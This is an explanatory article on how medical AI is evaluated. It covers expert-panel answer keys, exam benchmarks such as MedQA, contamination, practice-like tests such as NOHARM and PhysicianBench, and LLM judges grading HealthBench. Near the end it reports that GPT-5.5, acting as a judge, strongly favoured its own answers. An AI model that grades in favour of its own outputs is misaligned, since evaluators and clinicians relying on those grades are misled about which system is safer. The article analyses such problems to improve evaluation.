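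All five tools then performed disappointingly in the hospital's own tests. While looking for the reason, the radiologists began to examine how the experts had reached their answers and to question how reliable expert readings are. "Is the radiologist right? We don't know!" one staff member said of such readings. The experts who read mammograms for one tool's developers had worked without patients' earlier images, which radiologists consider it malpractice to ignore. The hospital's own answer keys were just as uncertain. For brain tumours, staff used outlines drawn by one senior specialist, and when they projected one on a screen, they could not agree where the tumour's edges should be.

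The developers of the two breast cancer tools had used a better answer key, biopsies or follow-up. But in most cases the hospital compared the tools' results with one radiologist's judgement. It therefore couldn't tell whether the tool or the radiologist was wrong when they disagreed, and both tools stalled.

The other three moved forward despite the same doubts. The staff thought their existing way of measuring brain tumours was so poor that almost anything would improve it. They could tolerate errors from the chest tool because it only moved urgent X-rays up the queue, and a radiologist would read every image anyway. We can't tell from one hospital how common such doubts are. But its experience shows that buyers can know experts supplied the "right answers" and not ask how reliable those answers are until they are disappointed with the tool.

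### When an expert scores like a coin

Elangovan and colleagues calculate the score an expert can expect when the answer key is a majority vote. They assume that a new expert picks the majority answer as often as the original panel did. If three of five radiologists see an enlarged heart, a sixth has a 60% chance of seeing one too, so even a skilled radiologist can expect only 60% accuracy on images with this split. The chance of matching the majority on at least 80 of 100 such images is about 1 in 60,000. On images with 90% agreement, the chance is 99%.

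Somebody who labels each image by tossing a coin can expect to score 50% in both cases. As agreement among experts approaches 50%, an expert's expected score also falls towards 50%. The paper concludes that highly uncertain labels may make an expert indistinguishable from a random labeller, and can make a weak AI system look as good as a doctor.

They tested this by comparing general-purpose AI models with three radiologists who had not helped to set the CheXpert reference. The accuracies for spotting tubes, pacemakers and other devices were:

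| Split among the five reference radiologists | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three against two | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| Four against one | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| All five agreed | 98% | 72% | 72% |

The models scored close to the radiologists on the contested images but 26 points below them on the clear ones. The paper also highlights enlarged hearts, where Gemini 3's F1 score was 0.66 overall, compared with 0.68 for the radiologists, but only 0.35 on unanimous images, compared with 0.70. This example is weaker evidence because only about six of the 162 unanimous images showed an enlarged heart.

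The claim about the coin also holds only when expert opinion is almost evenly divided. On images that split the panel three to two, the other radiologists still matched the majority about 63% of the time, averaged over all the findings. A five-person vote is also a rough measure of uncertainty. Five people tossing coins would be unanimous about 6% of the time, so the panel may have agreed by chance on some cases that look clear.

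Elangovan and colleagues recommend collecting several opinions per case and reporting results separately for each level of agreement, especially when even experts score poorly. This works well for exposing a system that is worse than doctors but is less useful for finding one that is better. On cases where the experts all agree, a system can at best match their score. A better system would outperform them where they are split or all wrong, but scoring by majority opinion may mark its correct answers there as mistakes.

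### Scoring against several experts at once

Another proposal is to drop the single right answer. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues, 2025) compares a system's agreement with doctors to the doctors' agreement with one another. The team collected 360 written consultations. In half, one medical expert played a patient with a scripted disease and another asked the questions. In the rest, an actor consulted an LLM. Seven resident physicians and eight LLMs read every dialogue and listed three possible diagnoses for each.

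Their two measures are RPAD and RRAD, short for the relative precision and relative recall of algorithmic diagnostics. In its stricter form, RRAD is:

RRAD = average share of dialogues where the system and a physician name a common diagnosis ÷ average share where two physicians do

RPAD measures agreement between the two lists as the proportion of all possible pairs of diagnoses that match. A value above 1 means that the system agrees with the physicians more than the physicians agree with one another. A more lenient form divides the system's best agreement with any physician by the lowest agreement between any two physicians, so a system can easily score above 1. A "hardness" setting from 0 to 1 blends the two forms.

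DeepSeek-V3 did best on the stricter form, with an RPAD of 1.15 for the first diagnosis and an RRAD of 1.16 for all three. The weakest models scored about 0.9. The results also depend on a program that decides whether two differently worded diagnoses match. It agreed with medical experts 98% of the time, but one of the paper's examples of a match pairs pelvic inflammatory disease, an infection of the reproductive organs, with interstitial cystitis, a bladder condition.

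Dividing a system's rate of agreement with doctors by the doctors' rate of agreement with each other makes scores fairer on hard cases, because the system no longer loses marks merely because doctors disagree. However, it still rewards imitating doctors, even when most of them are wrong. Suppose that in every case 60% of doctors favour one diagnosis and 40% favour another. Two random doctors agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A system that always gives the more popular diagnosis scores 0.60/0.52, or 1.15. If the less popular diagnosis is correct, a system that always gives it scores 0.40/0.52, or 0.77.

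DeepSeek-V3's score could therefore mean that it diagnoses very well or that it tends to give the conventional answer. Scoring the models against the scripted diseases could have helped distinguish the two, but the paper scores them only against the physicians. Physicians also disagree when they grade chatbots' free-text answers, so the problem is not limited to diagnoses.

### The case for expert panels

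Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) explain in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* that researchers use panels mainly because most conditions have no single error-free test. If evaluators refused to use expert judgement, many systems would go unevaluated, including dangerous ones that a panel could easily catch.

A panel can also be much more accurate than its members. If three readers each have 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity and make errors independently, their majority vote has about 94% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Using this vote as the reference in the earlier example would raise the perfect system's apparent sensitivity from 65% to about 93%.

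Experts on a panel who read the same image often make the same mistakes, and a vote won't correct those. If a tumour is too faint for any of them to see, adding more readers won't find it either. Giving the panel information that the AI system lacks, such as what later happened to the patient, does more to fix this than adding members.

Discussion can make the answer key inconsistent. Baltay and colleagues acknowledge that knees with identical sets of initial grades could receive different final grades after readers discussed them. *The LEADING guideline* sets reporting standards for expert panels because earlier guidelines did not fully cover how experts reach a joint diagnosis. If a study reports the initial votes, for example, others can see how much of the final agreement came from discussion.

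In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, Mermel (2021) argues that developers should claim accuracy, sensitivity or specificity only if their reference standard is a widely agreed test or, if there is none, a substitute that closely tracks patients' clinical outcomes. Otherwise, they should claim only "agreement". The imitator's makers could truthfully advertise 80% agreement with the panel's positive diagnoses, but not 80% sensitivity, because the imitator finds only 68% of the people who are ill.

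## Why do high scores on medical tests say little about clinical work?

Exam questions seem to avoid the problem with expert panels, because their writers decide the right answer in advance. The best-known set for LLMs, MedQA, has 1,273 test questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Each describes a patient, asks about the diagnosis or the next step in care, and offers four options.

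In an invented test question, a woman who is ten weeks pregnant feels burning when she urinates, and a urine culture grows *E. coli*. She has no fever or allergies. Which treatment is best: cephalexin, ciprofloxacin, doxycycline or none? The answer is cephalexin, because doctors avoid the other two antibiotics in pregnancy and an untreated infection can spread to the kidneys.

### A test that no longer separates the best models

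Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, ran 14 models on MedQA in September 2026. All beat the 60% pass mark for humans, and ten beat GPT-4's 2023 score of 86.1%. Two models shared the top score of 94.7%, well above the paper's figure of 87% for human experts. The best four differed by only nine questions, within the margin of error. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives 96.5% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

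When scores are this high, errors in the answer key start to matter. Nananukul and Kejriwal also used three other medical question sets, and across all four, twelve of the models missed the same 107 questions. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer. They may have learned the same mistake from similar training data, but another AI model audited the key's answers to the 107 questions and judged 65 of them wrong, outdated or ambiguous, though no clinician has checked those judgments.

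A harder exam can still separate models that score almost the same on an easier one. *KMed-31B Technical Report* lists scores for three Google models, which got between 92.5% and 96.5% on MedQA but 44%, 59% and 71% on MedXpertQA, another multiple-choice test. Neither test shows whether skill at answering exam questions is the skill patients need.

### What an exam score is supposed to measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. MedQA's construct validity as a test of clinical ability depends on how much of clinical work its questions cover.

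The exam question in the invented example leaves out most of a doctor's work. A real patient may not know that she is pregnant, or may complain only of feeling unwell. Her doctor has to ask the right questions, order the culture, decide whether to treat before the result arrives, check the record for allergies and make sure she comes back if she gets worse. The exam question tests one decision at the end of this process and narrows it to four choices.

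Licensing examinations leave out most of these tasks too, but people who take them face other checks as well, and they train with patients under supervision. An LLM can pass without ever having to take a patient's history, so its score is weaker evidence of its other abilities than a person's would be.

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang et al., 2025) cites studies in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written cases to 62.7% when the models had to get the information by talking with a patient.

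### Taking away the right option

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models still find the answer when the familiar option is missing. They replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". If the correct option were cephalexin, for example, the new option would replace it and would be correct because the other three are all bad choices. A clinician confirmed that the new option was right in 68 of the altered questions.

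All six models did worse on these 68 questions than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84% and o3-mini from 96% to 79%. Both are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81% to 43%, and the other three models lost between 26 and 37 percentage points.

The experiment shows that the scores depend heavily on the format, but not that the models can't reason. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would keep its score, because the medicine hasn't changed. But choosing "None of the other answers" requires confidence that every other option is wrong, while choosing cephalexin only requires seeing that it is better than the other options. Doctors might find this harder too, but the study didn't test any.

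Nananukul and Kejriwal went further and removed all the answer options. Twelve models answered 2,576 questions in their own words, and another LLM judged whether each answer matched the answer key. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least about 24 percentage points.

This drop probably exaggerates the weakness. A model that answered the invented question with fosfomycin, another antibiotic that doctors use in pregnancy, would lose the mark because the answer key lists cephalexin. Some questions also can't be answered without their options, such as one that asks for "the true statement" about a child's molar tooth. An outside expert, a veterinarian, agreed with the judge on 49 of 50 verdicts, but this mainly shows that the judge applied the key correctly, not that the rejected answers would have been bad for a patient.

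Still, badly posed questions are unlikely to explain the whole drop, since the average drop was also close to 28 points on MedBullets, a set of patient cases with questions about diagnosis or treatment. Multiple-choice scores also understate how far small models trail larger ones. This matters because a hospital may prefer a small model that it can run without sending patient data outside. The larger model from each company led the smaller one by an average of 10.1 points with the answer options and 13.4 without them.

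### Answering without the image

Some medical benchmarks pair each question with an image, such as an X-ray. *The Illusion of Readiness*, a 2025 paper from Microsoft Research, describes stress tests of six leading models on six of these benchmarks. In these tests, the models often still guessed correctly without the image. They also changed their answers after trivial changes to the prompt and gave convincing but flawed explanations.

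When a model answers correctly without the image, that is partly a flaw in the benchmark. If the text describes a lifelong smoker who has lost weight and is coughing blood, a doctor could also guess what the X-ray shows. Still, testing without images shows that some scores are a poor measure of image reading. Suppose a model scores 70% with the images and 60% without them. A buyer who took the 70% as a measure of its skill with X-rays would be badly misled, because the images added only 10 points. The model might still read images well, but a benchmark on which it can score 60% without them is a poor test of that skill.

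### Have the models seen the questions before?

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) explains that MedQA includes 10,178 questions that developers may freely use for training. The concern is the 1,273 test questions, which are also public and appear on many websites. A model that has memorized their answers could score well on them and do worse with a new patient. Many developers don't disclose their training data, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs of contamination.

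Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The best models succeeded about a quarter of the time, and the weakest 9% of the time. On average, the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others.

A model that reconstructs a question from its answer options may have memorized it, but it may also have inferred it from the options. Someone who sees "cephalexin, ciprofloxacin, doxycycline, no treatment" might well guess that the question concerns an infection in pregnancy. The successful reconstructions contained on average only 18.5% of the original's words, with rarer words counting for more, so most were far from word-for-word copies. Easy questions may also be easier to reconstruct.

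Even if memory explained the whole 7.4-point difference, it would add only about two points to the score of a model that can reconstruct a quarter of the questions. This estimate could be too low, because a model may have stored an answer without being able to reproduce the question. But contamination seems to matter less here than the answer options.

Benchmark designers can reduce the problem by keeping some questions secret or replacing them regularly. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) presents MedEvalArena, a benchmark whose users can generate new questions.

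### Tests that come closer to practice

Medical schools have long had formats that test more than recall. In a script concordance test, a student reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, then receives a new fact and rates how much more or less likely it makes the diagnosis. For example, a student might read about a smoker with a persistent cough and possible lung cancer, learn that the chest X-ray is normal, and choose a rating from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

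*Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) explains that the score reflects how closely the student's judgements match those of an expert panel. Suppose six of ten experts choose −1, three choose −2 and one chooses 0. Under a common scoring rule, −1 earns a full mark, −2 half a mark and 0 a sixth of a mark. This allows for uncertainty much better than a single right answer does. But an LLM that judged the evidence better than the panel would lose marks, as it would when scored against the panels that label X-rays.

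Some medical benchmarks test knowledge, while others imitate practice by using conversations, patient records or requests for advice. Gong and colleagues reviewed 39 medical LLM benchmarks and found that leading models scored 84–90% on the knowledge benchmarks but 45–69% on those that imitate practice. The difference doesn't measure how much skill the models lose in a clinic, because the reviewers used the scores as originally published, and a percentage can mean correct diagnoses on one benchmark and points earned for a free-text answer on another.

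*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes NOHARM, a benchmark that measures the harm a model's advice could do. It uses 100 written requests for advice that doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, with details changed to protect patients. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9 for its balance of benefit and harm. A model makes a severe error if it recommends an action that all three rated 1 or omits one that all three rated 9.

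One case involves a woman with advanced skin cancer who had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving it more slowly, with drugs to prevent another reaction.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more often than any system's advice.

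These percentages are based on the assumption that a doctor would follow the advice as a complete plan. The LLM that graded the answers also often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. The rates therefore don't predict how many patients would be harmed, but they are useful for comparing systems.

Wu and colleagues also made ten variants of each case by changing details that shouldn't affect the advice, such as adding an unrelated past illness. Every model did worse on this test, but the scores were based on the worst result across the variants, which random variation alone would lower somewhat. Wu and colleagues kept 70% of the cases secret to guard against contamination. Two models they deliberately trained or prompted with the public cases scored almost perfectly on those but not on the secret ones, and no other model showed this pattern.

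NOHARM supplies the relevant facts in the request, whereas in PhysicianBench (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) the model has to find them. It works in a copy of a hospital record system, where it can search a patient's notes and test results, prescribe drugs, order scans and write up its plan. The 100 tasks come from real Stanford consultations and take an average of 27 such steps. Software checks, for example, whether the model entered a prescription with the right dose, and an LLM grades the reasoning and the notes.

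| Model | Tasks completed in one attempt | Tasks completed in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.7% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.5% on MedQA but completed only 6% of these tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed three times as many, despite a slightly lower MedQA score of 94.4%.

The contrast is partly due to the scoring. Each task has about seven checkpoints, and a model must pass all of them. A model that passed each checkpoint independently 90% of the time would complete only 48% of seven-checkpoint tasks, and one that passed each 67% of the time would complete 6%. The two best models rarely reached a wrong conclusion. More often, they left out something the graders required, such as a dose or a plan for monitoring the patient, or wrote in their notes that a test was needed but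 never ordered it.

A forgotten order can matter a great deal to a patient, so counting it as a failure is reasonable. But Liu and colleagues compare 12 models with one another and not with physicians, so we don't know how many tasks a busy doctor would complete in full. PhysicianBench and NOHARM both rely on consultations from Stanford, and models might perform differently on routine visits or in hospitals with fewer specialists.

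*How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, 2026) recommends that future benchmarks assess the whole process of reaching a decision. A correct diagnosis after a string of unnecessary scans is worse than the same diagnosis after one blood test, but a test that scores only the final answer gives both the same score. The paper also recommends that benchmarks accept a range of sound approaches, because doctors can often treat the same patient safely in several ways.

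### Which patients and problems the benchmarks cover

Few studies test LLMs on data from real patient care. Gong and colleagues cite a systematic review in which only 5% of studies did.

Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, looked at what people ask in six public benchmarks of health questions from consumers. They used an LLM to sort 18,707 questions by topic and purpose, and two physicians who checked a sample found 97% of the labels reasonable. The mix differs sharply from the reasons Americans visit a doctor's office:

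| Purpose | Share of benchmark questions | Share of office visits |
|---|---|---|
| New symptoms | 24% | 24% |
| Managing a chronic condition | 5.5% | 39% |
| Preventive care | 2.7% | 23% |

Only 110 questions included text copied from a medical record, although patients increasingly ask chatbots to explain such documents. Suicidal thoughts came up in 73 questions, but only nine of these were in the newer benchmarks, which include conversations with chatbots.

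Office visits are an imperfect yardstick, because people may take different problems to a chatbot than to a doctor. Rajkomar and colleagues argue that a high average score on these benchmarks provides almost no evidence of how well a model handles the missing topics, though they don't claim that models do worse on them. Because diabetes appears in just 1.3% of the questions, a model could give dangerous advice about insulin doses and lose hardly any marks.

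### The case for keeping exam benchmarks

Exam benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat. Nananukul and Kejriwal paid about $61 to run twelve models on 3,076 multiple-choice questions, while NOHARM needed 29 physicians to produce 12,747 ratings. Because the questions stay the same, anyone can compare a new model with one from years ago. The best MedQA score rose from 60.2% in 2022 to 94.7% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's 2026 tests. Some of that rise may reflect contamination or skill with the format, but it would be hard to explain without a large gain in medical knowledge.

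Medical tests also identify weak systems. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 67.5% on MedQA, and a hospital could reasonably reject it on that basis without paying for a more realistic test. Most clinical work requires medical knowledge, even though that knowledge isn't enough on its own. A high score can justify further testing, but the results for Gemini and DeepSeek suggest that test scores are a poor way to choose between leading models.

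Some of these faults may be limited to older models. The "None of the other answers" experiment used models available by early 2025, and the two reasoning models lost the fewest points, so current models may lose fewer still. But the large drop without answer options appeared in models released as recently as July 2026, and NOHARM found that 2026 models were still sensitive to irrelevant details.

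The PhysicianBench scores may already be out of date. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, completed 27.7% of the tasks, and GPT-5.5, released the following month, completed 46.3%.

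## How are free-text medical answers graded, and how reliable are the grades?

Grading a free-text medical answer requires judging whether it is right, complete and safe, whereas a computer can grade a multiple-choice answer by comparing letters. Doctors can make these judgments, but they are too slow and expensive to read every answer from every new model. Developers therefore have doctors write a rubric, a list of criteria by which an answer earns or loses points. A language model, called an LLM judge, then decides which criteria each answer meets.

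The best-known benchmark of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for them, about ten per conversation.

### From an answer to a score

Suppose a mother writes that her five-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.3 °C but is feeding well, and asks whether she can wait until morning. She shouldn't, because a fever at this age can be the only sign of a dangerous infection. A physician writes criteria for the reply, each worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a good reply would avoid. In this invented example, two models reply:

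| Criterion | Points | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the baby needs urgent medical care now | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Explains that young babies can be seriously ill with few signs | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Asks how she measured the temperature | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Uses words a worried parent can follow | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Says that waiting until morning is safe | −9 | 0 | −9 |
| Total out of 20 | | 12 (60%) | 1 (5%) |

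The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, is given the conversation, the reply and a criterion, and labels the criterion as met or not met. Software then adds up the points and divides the sum by the total a perfect reply would earn, here 20. A model's score on the benchmark is its average over all the conversations.

A single grading error can change a score a lot. If GPT-4.1 overlooked the false reassurance in the second reply, that reply would get 50% instead of 5%. The points are also a matter of opinion. If a physician deducted 5 points for the reassurance instead of 9, the reply would get 25%.

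### How well the judge agrees with physicians

To check the judge, OpenAI collected 60,896 decisions by physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. It concluded that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. *Position*, a 2026 paper in which Kaul and Khurshid argue that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, takes a closer look at 5,105 cases where the question was whether an answer was factually accurate. Two physicians and GPT-4.1 judged each one:

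| | Both physicians said accurate | Physicians disagreed | Both physicians said inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 said accurate | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| GPT-4.1 said inaccurate | 221 | 208 | 205 |

The two physicians agreed with each other in 75% of cases, and GPT-4.1 agreed with a randomly chosen one of them in 79%. The physicians considered most answers accurate, so a judge that passed every answer would also have agreed with them 79% of the time. Kappa works out to only 0.26 between the physicians and 0.24 between GPT-4.1 and a physician, not far above chance.

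The right-hand column is more worrying because GPT-4.1 passed the answer in 246 of the 451 cases (55%) where both physicians thought it contained an error.

Kaul and Khurshid point out that none of this shows who was right, because the only reference is the physicians' opinion. GPT-4.1 could have been right every time and the physicians 78.5% of the time, or the physicians could have been right 87.6% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 66.2%. The agreement figures in the table are equally compatible with both extremes, though neither is likely.

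The judge's random mistakes partly cancel out when a benchmark averages thousands of answers. But if the judge tends to miss factual errors, averaging won't help, and models that make confident mistakes will score too high.

### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which covers work that clinicians might give to a chatbot: consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. OpenAI chose its 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates and deliberately made them hard. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the tasks came from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and the benchmark overrepresents the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

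The top score at launch was 59.0, for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for health professionals. The same model scored 48.1 outside that product, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and physician-written answers scored 43.7. Because of how OpenAI selected the tasks, a score of 59 doesn't mean the system gets 41% of ordinary clinical requests wrong.

OpenAI built this benchmark and tested its own models on it, but the data are public, so others can check the results. In June 2026 the company said that GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model for free users, performs about as well as its frontier models on its health evaluations. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI had not published those results for outside review.

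### Do the criteria match the guidelines?

HealthBench Professional has 1,135 criteria, only about two per task, so each one has a large effect on a task's score. Kaul and Khurshid checked them against clinical guidelines and similar authoritative documents. They set aside 150 criteria that weren't about medical facts or decisions, such as those on formatting. They found a supporting passage for 881 (89%) of the other 985. The cited document didn't cover the matter in 67 cases and contradicted the criterion in 28. In the remaining nine, it reported a lack of evidence or consensus.

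An LLM did most of the matching, and the two researchers checked its work by hand. They allow for an error rate of up to 3%, so they claim only that about 86% of the criteria have support. This suggests that few of the criteria reflect only one physician's preference. The 28 conflicts are harder to interpret, because a physician may have been wrong or may have known of evidence newer than the guideline. In either case, a model that followed the guideline would lose points.

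Large studies suggest that doctors follow guidelines only about 55–60% of the time. Kaul and Khurshid suspect that physicians who write criteria for an abstract case rely on official documents instead of their full experience. That may be true, but busy doctors sometimes depart from guidelines because they forgot them or never learned them, and a rubric shouldn't reproduce those lapses.

### Why a guideline is not an outcome

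A guideline gives general advice based on earlier studies and expert consensus, and the judge checks whether an answer follows it. Even when a criterion matches the guideline perfectly, the grade doesn't measure whether treatment works, because nobody observes whether a patient who acted on the answer got better.

*Position* illustrates the problem with a published case. An 87-year-old woman had worsening heart failure and swollen feet, and often failed to take her medicines. One of them, diltiazem, was causing the swelling. Another, furosemide, was meant to reduce the swelling but was worsening her potassium deficiency. Her doctor replaced diltiazem, lowered the dose of furosemide, and successfully treated both the heart condition and the swelling.

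When Kaul and Khurshid gave the case to OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, it recommended more furosemide and two additional drugs. It called this plan "guideline-directed", and the plan might well have scored highly on a rubric based on the heart failure guideline. But the researchers picked this case to make their point, and one patient's recovery doesn't prove that OpenEvidence's plan would have failed.

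They want evaluators to test whether models can predict the results of randomised trials, so that answers are graded against what happened to patients. Very few such tests exist. Among 789 published evaluations of LLMs that touched on treatment, the researchers found 180 reusable benchmarks focused on it, only 16 of which used real patients' outcomes. They accept that people should still judge qualities such as empathy.

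### Two studies with opposite rankings

Two studies from June 2026 reached opposite conclusions about OpenEvidence. The tool's maker estimates that 40% of US physicians use it, according to a news article by Spichak for the medical publisher JMIR.

The first, published in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June, compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, another tool for clinicians, with three general-purpose models. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the general models won on all three tests. On HealthBench, GPT-5.2 scored 88, Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 77, while OpenEvidence scored 62.6 and UpToDate 61.3. The differences on MedQA were smaller, and Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions out of 500. Clinicians who rated answers to 100 real queries also preferred the general models, and rated the clinical tools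 about as highly as the AI summaries in Google Search.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to compare pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. OpenEvidence ranked first for accuracy, usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness. Each system's main score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored about −2, and GPT-5.5 scored −21. The raters often saw no difference between answers, and judged Claude and Gemini equally accurate in about 45% of the comparisons between those two systems.

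| | *Nature Medicine* study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 from MedQA, 500 from HealthBench, 100 real queries to a workplace version of ChatGPT | 620 real queries to OpenEvidence, 187 questions from HealthBench |
| Human raters | 12 clinicians at one institution | 149 physicians in 36 US states, matched to questions by specialty |
| Scoring | Answer key for MedQA, rubric for HealthBench, four-point scale for each answer to a real query | Choice between two answers, on a five-point scale |
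| Interests | Senior author consults for Google, which makes Gemini | OpenEvidence helped to plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the raters |
| Best rated | General models | OpenEvidence |

In each study, the real queries came from users of a product on the side that did better. Doctors may take different questions to ChatGPT than to OpenEvidence, and each company has presumably tuned its product to the questions it receives. Feng and colleagues suggest this as one explanation.

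Differences in the questions can't fully explain the reversal, because both studies also used HealthBench questions. Feng's raters still preferred OpenEvidence on these, although its lead in accuracy fell to 14 points. In the *Nature Medicine* study, OpenEvidence was 14 points behind the weakest general model on the same benchmark. The studies used different samples and some different models, but they also graded answers differently, which seems likely to have caused much of the reversal.

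*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the first study, found that the general models' lead was clearest on emergency referrals and on adapting the language to the reader's expertise. A tool built for doctors may not tell its user to go to an emergency department or explain a medical term. It could lose points under the rubric for these omissions, even though a specialist looking for a quick, well-sourced answer wouldn't mind them.

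That preprint also shows how much the score can depend on the method. The clinical tools have the same MedQA scores in the preprint as in the published article, which suggests that the team reused the tools' answers. Yet their HealthBench scores fell from 74.3 to 62.6 for OpenEvidence and from 75.2 to 61.3 for UpToDate, so the grading had probably changed. If the team reused the answers, it also compared general models from 2026 with clinical tools from autumn 2025, whereas Feng and colleagues tested the June 2026 version of OpenEvidence.

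Answer length also affected the preferences. Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and its deficit in accuracy disappeared when its answer was longer. Length may therefore explain much of GPT-5.5's last place, but not OpenEvidence's first place, since OpenEvidence led even when its answer was shorter.

Both studies have weaknesses that should make a buyer cautious. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer wrote that the design and inferences of the first study, as initially submitted to *Nature Medicine*, had "fundamental flaws". In the second study, OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians and only 1.2% completed the survey. About half of these had an OpenEvidence account and may have recognised its style. Physicians without an account also preferred it for accuracy, but by 23 points instead of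 34. The researchers have no affiliation with the company, fixed the analysis in advance and ran it without knowing which system was which, so the bigger concern is which physicians chose to respond.

The raters in the second study also disagreed with one another. When two physicians compared the same pair of answers, their ratings were within one step of each other about 75% of the time, compared with 52% if they had chosen at random from the five options.

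### Do LLM judges agree with specialists?

Feng and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same pairs of answers. The three models generally agreed with the specialists that OpenEvidence was best, but ranked the other systems differently. They measured agreement with the specialists using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Averaged over the five qualities, tau was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. Combining the three models' judgments didn't help, and the joint ranking had a tau of −0.07.

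GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially for accuracy and usefulness, although the specialists had ranked them last. The answers were not labelled as its own, but a model may favour text that resembles what it would write.

The judges' grades also showed larger gaps between the systems than the specialists' grades did. Suppose specialists prefer system A's answer in 40 of 100 comparisons, prefer system B's in 30 and see no difference in 30. A judge that chose A 70 times and B 30 times would turn a 10-point lead into a 40-point one. A developer who relied on that judge might mistake a small improvement for a large one.

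The experiment's design may explain some of this. The LLM judges were instructed to reserve ties for answers that were truly indistinguishable, which would produce larger gaps. The models also ran with minimal reasoning. With only four systems to rank, swapping two that have nearly equal scores, as Claude and Gemini did on accuracy, lowers tau by about 0.33.

These judges had no rubric, so the results may not apply to HealthBench. A specific criterion, such as whether an answer tells a mother to seek urgent care, makes it harder for a judge to favour its own style. But criteria such as "contains no factual errors" leave much more to the judge. When GPT-4.1 grades newer OpenAI models on such broad criteria, it would be sensible to check the grades with a judge from another company.

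### Combining benchmarks, judges and experts

In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), almost all of whom work at Google, propose combining several methods. Multiple-choice benchmarks would cheaply check a model's basic knowledge, LLM judges would grade large numbers of free-text answers, and experts would examine difficult cases and try to get the model to give dangerous advice. Developers would repeat these evaluations while they build the model, when they turn it into a product and after its release.

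The evaluation would cover accuracy, safety and usefulness separately, because an answer can be accurate but unsafe, or safe but too complicated for a patient to follow. The paper recommends that developers check the judge model's ratings against experts' ratings, and preferably use a judge from a different model family than the model under test. Experts are an imperfect check, according to the paper, since two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30–40% or more.

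To save experts' time, several automatic checks could clear low-risk answers and send doubtful ones to a clinician, but no clinician would see the answers that the checks wrongly cleared. If 100 answers contained factual errors and the only check was a judge that missed errors as often as GPT-4.1 did in OpenAI's data, about 55 would pass. Newer judges may be stricter, and several checks would catch more errors than one if they didn't all miss the same ones. A developer could estimate how many errors get through by sending experts a random sample of the cleared answers.

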